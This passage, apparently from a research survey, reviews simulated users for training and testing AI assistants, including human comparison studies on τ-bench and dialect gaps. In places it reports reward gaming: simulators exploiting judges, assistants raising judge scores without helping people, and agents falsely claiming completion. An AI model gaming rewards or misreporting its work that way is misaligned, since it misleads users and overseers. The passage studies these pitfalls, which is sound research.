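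Later simulators use more human data. *MIMESIS* starts with 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations between people and assistants, then adds 2,155 conversations in which users explained why they wrote each message.

Even a simulator trained to imitate human data has the fixed-history problem. It learns to continue recorded conversations, but then has to respond to a policy that behaves less and less like the assistant in those recordings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rewarding the simulator for responses that a second model can't distinguish from human ones. (Their conclusion describes this reward as part of the method, but their limitations section lists it as future work.) *TRACER* (2026) also uses rewards. It first trains its simulator on real dialogues, then has it hold new conversations with a fixed assistant and rewards it for following the course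 of the matching human dialogue.

### Whether practice teaches recovery

The main argument for interactive training is that it teaches a policy to recover from its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the tutor trained on flawless expert lessons. Their experiment doesn't recreate that situation, though, because the fixed histories appear to come from the untrained Gemma's own conversations, which included many mistakes and objections.

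The examples of improvement don't show much recovery either. In one run, the trained model solved 29 mathematics problems that the original did not. The researchers attribute 62% of these to solving the problem directly, 24% to reading the expression correctly at the first attempt, and 14% to using algebra before trying numbers. All three are ways of avoiding a mistake. The net gain was about 18 problems, so if that run was typical, the trained model also failed on around ten that the original had solved.

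One example concerns the values of $x$ for which $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$ is defined. The original model merged the two constants into $x^2 - 19$ and repeated the error through several corrections. The trained model gave the right answer immediately, so it had no error to correct. It also had an easier start, because the simulated user wrote out the whole formula in the first message, whereas with the original model the user began with a vague question about nested roots.

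The reward also encourages direct answers, because a correct final answer earns the full reward whether or not the student contributed anything. Wang and colleagues present the task as tutoring, in which the assistant should guide a student instead of revealing the solution, but the tests don't measure learning.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 language models in simulated conversations where the user's request was incomplete at first. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full request at once, and models that made a mistake generally failed to recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models have the necessary ability but misread what the user means. If so, practice at interpreting incomplete requests might help more than practice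 at correcting errors.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of earlier mistakes by asking models to keep a running total and inserting wrong answers into the history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was, even for very large models. But errors don't compound in every model or task. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness, possibly because they worked out each answer afresh. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had also found that language models lost some quality when continuing their own text, but that the loss did not increase as the text got longer.

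The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning improves recovery comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They inserted a wrong action into a task and let models continue from exactly the same point, before and after interactive training:

| Success after an inserted error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
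| Grid game | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Programming | 22.9% | 38.5% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better next action less than half the time, so its advantage was mainly in handling errors and in the later stages of a task. The tasks had no human or simulated user, and the experiment compared the trained model with an untrained one instead of one trained on fixed histories. But unlike the overall accuracy figures for Calibrated Interactive RL, the experiment directly measures recovery from errors.

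Practice alone may still not be enough. *PivotOPD* (2026) finds that after a serious mistake in a text game about household tasks, a model rarely tries the action that would fix it. GRPO has nothing to reinforce if all 32 conversations fail, so the method in *PivotOPD* teaches the recovery step explicitly. A user who objects clearly could also help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that models struggle to correct themselves on their own but often succeed when told where the error is. If the simulator never points out mistakes, the policy gets little practice at using such feedback, but a simulator that always explains them perfectly prepares it for unusually helpful users.

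Recovering from an error also takes time. Zhu and colleagues found that interactive training helped less when they allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks the untrained model did better. A simulated user who stays for seven exchanges can therefore make a policy look more capable than it would be with a customer who leaves after two wrong answers.

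## One assistant trained with different simulated users and tested on 283 people

The tests of Calibrated Interactive RL used a language model as the user, so they could not show whether fitting a simulator to users helps an assistant work with people. Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this question in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026). They trained copies of one assistant with four different simulated users, kept everything else the same, and asked people to compare the results. They argue that the best measure of a simulator is how well the assistant it trains works with people.

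### Four versions of the user

All four simulators started from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each received a short summary of what a user wanted, based on a real conversation in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

- The basic role-player uses CollabLLM's prompt and invents all of the user's messages.
- The second role-player has the same prompt but opens with the real user's first message.
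- The third also opens with a real message, and gets a randomly chosen persona. It may be impatient, ask for things the assistant can't do, or type carelessly.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict the user's messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations, including the point at which the user left. It too opens with a real message.

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues trained it with GRPO on groups of five conversations. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges, and 91% of WildChat conversations are no longer than that. All the conversations in a group used the same persona so that a conversation wouldn't score low relative to the group just because its simulated user was impatient. Two model judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, read each conversation along with the user's goal and rated the assistant's helpfulness from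 0 to 10, and the average of their ratings was the reward. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

### Choosing between two replies

The 283 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who the readers would be. Then they had a conversation of at least five turns, with two anonymous assistants answering side by side. At each turn, they picked the better reply and explained their choice, and the conversation continued from that reply.

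The test compared three assistants: the untrained model, the one trained with the basic role-player, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair. Ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
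| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player had no detectable benefit for people, but training with the fine-tuned simulator had a modest one. A win rate of 58% means about 2.9 wins over five turns, instead of the 2.5 expected by chance.

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and natural, but some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts and clean structure from the assistant trained with role-play, but often found its responses stiff, with too many bullet points.

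The simulated users for the two trained assistants differed in where their first message came from, as well as in how realistic they were afterward. The basic role-player generated its first message, while the fine-tuned simulator used one from a real person. A comparison with the assistant trained with the second role-player would have separated these two effects, but people didn't test that assistant.

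### Results on WildBench

An automated test, WildBench, included all four. It consists of 1,024 conversations that its creators held out from the WildChat release. The assistant writes only the last reply, and model judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. Suh and colleagues used three judges that had played no part in training.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
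|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The real first message accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator, and what the simulated user writes afterwards accounts for the other 4.9. The ranking was the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's conversations come from the same collection as the simulator's training data.

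The advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two subjects depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. The study with people involved only writing, so if they are right, it tested the kind of task where the choice of simulator matters most.

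They also trained an assistant without a simulator, by scoring single replies to real recorded conversations. It met 61.0% of the requirements, about the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than any trained with a role-player. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to a fixed history. Even so, the result shows that training on whole conversations with a poor simulator can be less useful than training on single replies to real people.

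Using a more capable model as the role-player helped little. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the third role-player with the newer Qwen3, in versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Assistants trained with these versions met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, with most of the gain coming from the largest model. This is probably because a larger model learns more from real users' messages during fine-tuning, whereas a more capable role-player only becomes more fluent than most users are.

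### Meeting an unfamiliar user

Suh and colleagues then tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with different versions of ChatGPT. The judges used in training gave the scores, which are converted here to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Basic role-player | Real first message | Personas | Fine-tuned |
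|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

(The columns show which simulator trained the assistant.)

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 88.5 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Part of this drop occurred because the fine-tuned simulator is more difficult, and the untrained assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with it. The gains from training are therefore a fairer comparison. The role-play-trained assistant gained 20 points with its own simulator but only 12 with the fine-tuned one, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 20 and 22.

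A developer who tested each assistant only on its own training simulator would see scores of 88.5 and 88.7, which are almost the same. Testing with several simulators reveals the problem cheaply, but it doesn't replace a test with people. Even with the fine-tuned user, the judges' scores showed a 12-point gain for the role-play-trained assistant, while the participants' ratings showed no improvement. The same judges had supplied its training reward, so it may have learned to raise their scores in ways that don't matter to people.

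The gap also widened in longer conversations. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the second role-player. When that role-player acted as the user, scores hardly changed with length. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the one trained with the role-player declined faster. It had never practised with follow-ups as awkward as the simulator's, so each one could lead to a weaker reply and a conversation even less like those it had trained on. The bound for inaccurate simulators allows errors to compound in this way.

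Another possible reason is that the longer conversations in this comparison are harder, since fine-tuned simulated users often leave when real users would. Harder conversations give a better assistant more chance to stand out. In the study with people, the better assistant's lead also tended to grow with each turn, although the samples were small. Both assistants in that study answered the same history, so one assistant's accumulated mistakes can't explain the trend, but greater skill at handling real people's follow-ups could.

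It is unclear how far these results extend to commercial assistants. A 3-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and a stronger one may already handle vague or awkward users well. All the data were in English, the simulated conversations stopped after five exchanges, and each combination of assistant and simulator was trained only once.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a turn or two, so that the fine-tuned simulator stays close to its training data. This would limit the simulator's errors, but it could also end the conversation before a clarifying question leads to a better answer.

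### Why CollabLLM did better with people

CollabLLM's assistant also trained with a role-playing user, yet people rated it above the original model. Suh and colleagues borrowed CollabLLM's user prompt and modelled their study on its writing tasks, but they don't explain why their own assistant trained with a role-playing user did no better than an untrained one.

The two results may differ less than they appear to. CollabLLM's lead in average ratings was small enough that it could be due to chance, and Suh and colleagues' confidence interval includes a small benefit.

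CollabLLM's training also differed. Its model first learned from GPT-4o's replies, whereas Suh and colleagues' assistant learned only from its own attempts. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, while CollabLLM also rewarded interactivity, and its human results were strongest on engagement.

Finally, the studies measured different things. CollabLLM's participants each worked with a single assistant and rated the finished document. In the later study, people compared two replies at every turn, so they could choose a full draft over a clarifying question before seeing how their answer to the question would affect later replies. This probably matters less here, because participants praised the role-play-trained assistant for its complete drafts, which suggests that it wasn't asking many questions.

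The most likely explanations seem to be imitation of GPT-4o and the reward for interactivity, since either could help even if the simulated user were unrealistic. Training CollabLLM's model with both kinds of simulator would help test this.

### Turning conversations around

The fine-tuned simulator uses the training method from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025). That paper's model, UserLM, is trained on ordinary logs of people talking to an assistant to predict the person's messages instead of the assistant's. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one for the user's decision to end the conversation.

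UserLM also receives a summary of the user's goal, so that researchers can steer it towards a particular task. The summary has to be vague, because if it contains every detail, the simulator just repeats it. Naous and colleagues also found that training UserLM worked better when they started from a raw language model than from one already trained as an assistant.

Assistants have habits that are hard to remove with a prompt. In one test, a model plays a user who asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user role only 39% of the time and otherwise tended to supply an answer. The weaker GPT-4o-mini stayed in that role 80% of the time, and UserLM, with 8 billion parameters, did so 94% of the time. UserLM was also far better at judging when to end a conversation.

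Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the tasks, so we don't know which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with real users. Some of the drop may be due to flaws in UserLM. It conveyed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with roughly 85% for the GPT-4o user, and often added demands to the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but perhaps less often.

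### Reasoning before each message

A simulated customer tends to give in when a salesperson pushes. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by making the simulator reason before each message. (Despite the name, this simulator comes from a different group, mainly at the Chinese company Meituan.) Each simulated user has a fixed background and personality, plus a state that changes during the conversation. In its reasoning, the simulator infers the agent's goal, decides what to do next, and updates the user's levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation.

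The simulator first learned from generated examples of such reasoning. Training with GRPO then rewarded it for staying in character, reasoning well, acting on its reasoning and resisting manipulation. On a test with 11 kinds of pressure, including false urgency and appeals to money already spent, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 76.6 out of 100, against 60.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 58.0 for DeepSeek-R1.

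For single replies under pressure, human evaluators also preferred UserLM-R1, choosing it in 168 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 42. But across whole conversations UserLM-R1 won 44 comparisons and lost 48, although Zhang and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. They also report that sales and recruitment agents trained with UserLM-R1 performed better than those trained with DeepSeek-R1, particularly with demanding users.

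This is useful if a developer wants to stop an agent from succeeding through tricks. Real customers often fall for false urgency, though, so a simulator rewarded for spotting every trap will underestimate how well such tricks work on people.

### Rewards for passing as human

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce what one person happened to write, but the same person could have written many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward messages that could pass as the real user's. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a judge the user's history and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be human, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

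$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

A message the judge can't tell apart from the real one scores 4 and gets a reward of 0.5. Any score of 5 or more gets 0.67, so the simulator receives no extra reward for messages that seem far more human than the real one. The researchers added this cap because the simulator had learned to exploit the judge in early experiments.

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and recruited 360 people to guess which message was real. In chatbot conversations, people picked the simulated message as the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning alone. For Reddit comments, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation should score 50%, so the higher chatbot score may mean the simulator learned what people expect a human message to look like, even with the cap in place. The test covered only one message at a time, and the researchers have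 not yet used the simulator to train an assistant.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, instead train a detector on whole conversations and update it as the simulator improves. They worked with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and started from a simulator fine-tuned on up to 160,000 real sessions. Each round has three steps:

1. The simulator holds new conversations, and a fresh detector learns to distinguish them from real ones. After every user message, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real.
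2. Each simulated message gets a reward for how much it changes that estimate: $r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$.
3. At the most and least convincing messages, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The best and worst form a pair, and DPO trains the simulator to prefer the better one.

Because of the logarithms, the same increase in the detector's estimate earns more reward when the estimate is already high. An increase from 50% to 55% earns about 0.20, while an increase from 90% to 95% earns about 0.75.

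Extra training made the simulator more useful for finding faults in the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues compared how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with simulated users and with real ones. The correlation between the two error rates rose from 0.53 after fine-tuning to 0.82 after two rounds of extra training, then fell to 0.78 after a third. Prompted GPT-4o reached only 0.48 because the users it simulated were too compliant. The extra training also restored some of the varied vocabulary that the simulator had lost when fine-tuned on more sessions.

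The detector's accuracy was about 53% on the opening message and rose to 87 to 90% by the 25th turn, with overall accuracies of 74.0% and 76.5%. The abstract's description of accuracy falling to "near-random levels" therefore fits the opening message but not the overall results. Small differences between simulated and real users become easier to detect over a long conversation. Zhu and colleagues used the simulator only to evaluate chatbots and left training with it to future work.

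### Staying the same person

*Persona drift* happens when a simulator stops behaving like its assigned character partway through a conversation. For example, a simulator playing a hesitant beginner may begin to sound like an expert.

*SPASM* (2026) measures this by asking the simulator the same questions before and during a conversation, about its concerns, emotions and motivation. A language model converts each answer $r_t$ into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift is the distance from the original answer:

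$$\text{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}\big(\text{emb}(r_t),\, \text{emb}(r_0)\big).$$

A distance of zero means that the two lists point in the same direction. A larger distance does not always indicate a problem, because some change is realistic. For example, an anxious customer should sound calmer once the assistant has solved the problem.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the simulator directly to avoid drift. A model judge scores how consistent the simulated person is, and PPO uses those scores as rewards. This can correct contradictions that a prompt fails to prevent. However, a consistent simulator can still be unrealistic, for example if its character mentions the same hobby in every message. The reward therefore works best when combined with another method that encourages realism, such as fine-tuning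 on real messages.

Fine-tuning by itself seems to reduce drift somewhat. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated people in civic meetings and measured how accurately a classifier could identify each speaker early and late in the discussion. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning was better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Some fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, apparently because the growing transcript looked more like their training data.

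### Simulated users who rate the assistant

In all of these methods, the simulator mainly produces the user's messages, but dissatisfied people often rephrase a request without complaining. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) presents simulators that also produce a private evaluation before each message. The evaluation contains the user's thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed instructions, and whether the user is about to criticise or praise it.

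WildChat doesn't record what its users were thinking, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and wrote about 239,000 of these evaluations for training. The researchers checked the simulators' ratings against real ones from 909 conversations. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted simulators of the same size. These correlations are still low enough that an assistant could earn many high ratings from the simulator that people would not give.

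They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, using either an external judge or the simulated user's own rating as the reward, and tested it on WildBench:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Training computation ($10^{19}$ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | User's rating | 40.5% | 2.1 |
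| Fine-tuned, messages only | Judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | Judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | User's rating | 41.4% | 2.5 |

Dropping the judge cut the computation by more than half without any loss of quality. The choice of simulator mattered much less than in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Replacing a prompted simulated user with an ordinary fine-tuned one added 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 points in the earlier experiment for an assistant of the same size, when both kinds of user opened with a real message. The new simulators were smaller, at 4 billion parameters, and the reward came after every turn instead of once per conversation, but the experiments don't show which difference was responsible. No people tested the new assistants.

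The researchers told Gemini to consider only problems that a user could notice, which makes the user's ratings more lifelike. But the assistant learns from those ratings, so it isn't penalized for a confident wrong answer if the user would have believed it.

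## Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

Suh and colleagues judged each simulator by the assistant it trained. Zhou and colleagues made a more direct check in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Using τ-bench, a popular test for customer-service agents, they had people and simulators play the same customer with the same agent and compared the conversations.

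τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The customer gets written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat for particular models, but only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The agent can't see these instructions. It talks to the customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow company policy. At the end, an automatic check awards 1 if the database is exactly as expected and the agent has supplied any information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. Normally, a language model plays the customer.

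Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer. Together they covered each task three times, in 495 conversations. Afterwards they answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation, and it also served 31 simulators, which answered the same survey. Of these, 27 were general-purpose models prompted to act as customers, and four were trained to imitate people or characters.

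### The User-Sim Index

The researchers combined their comparisons into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of its six components describe behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), how the customer gives information ($D_2$), clarification and certainty ($D_3$), and reactions to errors ($D_4$). Each is an average over several simple measures, such as the percentage of messages with at most three words. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

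$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

People wrote such short messages 29.0% of the time and GPT-4o 1.0% of the time, so GPT-4o scores $200 \times 1.0 / 30.0 = 6.7$. The same calculation for three other measures gives:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
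| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| Switch to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The fifth component uses the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people. The researchers group tasks by difficulty, take the size of the gap in each group, and average the gaps. Suppose half the tasks are hard and the agent completes 30% of them with the simulator and 40% with people, while on the easy half the figures are 90% and 70%. The overall success rates, 60% and 55%, look close, but the calibration error is 15 points because the two mistakes don't cancel. The last component uses the mean absolute error (MAE) between the simulator's survey answers and people's. The index is then

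$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + 100(1-\mathrm{MAE})\big].$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.9, which reflects how well separate batches of human conversations agreed with one another. An appendix gives 92.7 for people and different calibration errors for many simulators, which change some scores by up to 4.3 points, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still leads with 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9.

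The index depends on ratios, so rare behaviour can affect the score a great deal. A simulator that never asks for clarification scores 0 on that measure even if people ask for it in only 0.8% of messages. The index also compares averages, so a simulator could score well by behaving like the average customer every time. The measures of reactions to errors count words such as "frustrated" or "unacceptable" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

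### An easier kind of customer

For example, in one transcribed task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed only those, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and its conversation took three turns.

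In another task, the agent had trouble finding the right flight reservation. The human customer bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different route.

With people, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks. With most general-purpose simulators, it completed more, up to 77.8%. The true gap could be larger, because the researchers kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 rated as adequate role-play, and some of the discarded customers may have been confused or careless in realistic ways. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted.

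*MIMESIS* reports an even wider gap on τ-bench between success rates with three commercial simulators (82.4 to 84.4%) and with people (63.6%). It names GPT-5.5 as the agent, but its human figure is identical to the one from the 451-person study, in which people talked to the older GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from that study, some of the gap reflects a better agent.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer is told to end the conversation only when its goal is satisfied, so it can't lose interest in the refund or decide to shop elsewhere. The 451 participants were also acting, with assigned goals and none of their own money at stake, so the study can't show how often real customers give up.

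### What a policy would learn from such customers

This study tested the 31 simulators for evaluation but didn't train an agent with any of them, so we have to infer how their behavior would affect a trained policy.

A simulated customer who gives all the details at once leaves the policy little reason to ask questions, a problem that Hong and colleagues also had with their imagined users. When a real customer leaves something out, the policy will guess.

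A simulated user that writes full, polished sentences gives the policy little practice with fragments, though this may be a less serious problem. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes an agent for mobile robots that asks a user for help identifying its target. Real users' answers averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user, but the trained agent succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with people and 29 with the simulator. Most of the small drop came from answers that didn't distinguish the target from similar objects. Short answers seem to cause failures mainly when they leave out something the agent needs.

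If the simulated customer says thank you however badly the conversation is going, the policy can't learn that a curt reply often means its last step was wrong. GPT-4o also expressed doubt even when its instructions were clear, so a policy trained with it could learn to ignore "maybe" and press on with a customer who really is unsure.

The lack of pushback is probably the most harmful difference, because a simulated customer who patiently tries another approach after each error lets the agent eventually reach the right database state and collect the full reward. The automatic check would catch a bag added to the wrong reservation, but it wouldn't detect that the customer had to correct the agent three times. When the reward depends on the user's reaction, the agent can earn it without delivering what the user asked for. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*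 (2026), an agent delivered instructions for making logo and banner files elsewhere instead of the files themselves, and the simulated user called the package "perfect". In another, the simulated user debugged the agent's program for it.

### When the reward and the customer disagree

A policy trained on τ-bench would normally learn from the automatic check, so Zhou and colleagues compared that check with the customers' verdicts. Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore slightly more likely to be satisfied with the outcome of a conversation scored as a failure than one scored as a success. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same in both groups.

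Either the check or the customer can be wrong, so 70.6% isn't the check's error rate. The check accepts only one final state of the database, so it can reject a valid alternative solution, and some τ-bench tasks have known faults. Customers see only the chat, so they may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card. In the Cambridge telephone experiments, callers often credited a competent system with tasks it hadn't completed. The researchers don't report how many of the disagreements came from each cause.

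Some of the 33% also arises because the survey and the automatic check measured different things. Customers could answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. The automatic check gave a score of 1 in 81% of these cases, presumably because refusing was correct. The customer's answer and the score can both be right when the customer wanted an exception that the employer didn't want to grant.

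Training on either signal alone could mislead a policy. The automatic check would discourage the behaviour in about 127 of the 495 conversations, although the customers thought those had gone well. A policy trained on the customers' verdicts could earn reward by confidently saying that everything was done.

Simulated ratings don't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three levels. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher, on a five-level scale, but its ratings for task completion were slightly lower. Training on such ratings would do little to make the agent less robotic, because the simulated customer already rates it as natural.

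### An attempt to fix the simulator by prompting

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator about these faults. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
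| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with long dashes | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

With the new prompt, the simulator was less polite and less quick to reveal all its information, but it expressed too much uncertainty and used fewer emotional words, even though the prompt asked for frustration. Most of the fall in the index comes from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. Small changes can move that score a lot because the behaviour is rare, and the drop in emotional words from 1.3% to 0.7% alone takes one of its measures from 100 to 70. The worse calibration is harder to dismiss, since it concerns how often the agent succeeded.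 The researchers tried only one new prompt on one model, and they don't conclude that prompting can never work.

### The users that simulators represent worst

The 451 participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared different groups of users. They recruited speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English in three age groups, along with people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person tried four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the agent averaged a 50% success rate with a simulated customer, also GPT-4o.

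| Group | Success with people | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
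| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator predicted the average success rate reasonably well for Standard American English speakers but poorly for African American Vernacular English speakers. The difference between these two groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Because one group was White and the other Black, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. Differences between the countries were not significant. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

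Part of the calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the simulator's results in five runs and compared people's results with those same runs. An agent that fails a task all five times has probably had some bad luck, so it will tend to do better on the next attempt whoever the customer is. This effect can't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

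The two American groups were almost identical on simple measures of style, with messages averaging 12.6 and 12.4 words and polite expressions in 19.1% and 19.7% of them. Yet the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 25.2% of tasks for one group and 39.0% for the other. Matching a simulator to people's average message length and politeness would therefore not be enough to prepare a policy for both groups.

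Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. The customer was mainly responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people, because they misunderstood something or only partly followed instructions. The simulated customer was mainly responsible for 40.0% of the failures with the simulator. A policy trained with the simulator would get less practice at noticing when a customer has misunderstood something.

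Changing the simulator's prompt lowered the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Telling the simulator to be less polite cut the error by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for African American Vernacular English speakers, but raised it by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city cut the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

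### Why fine-tuned simulators score badly here

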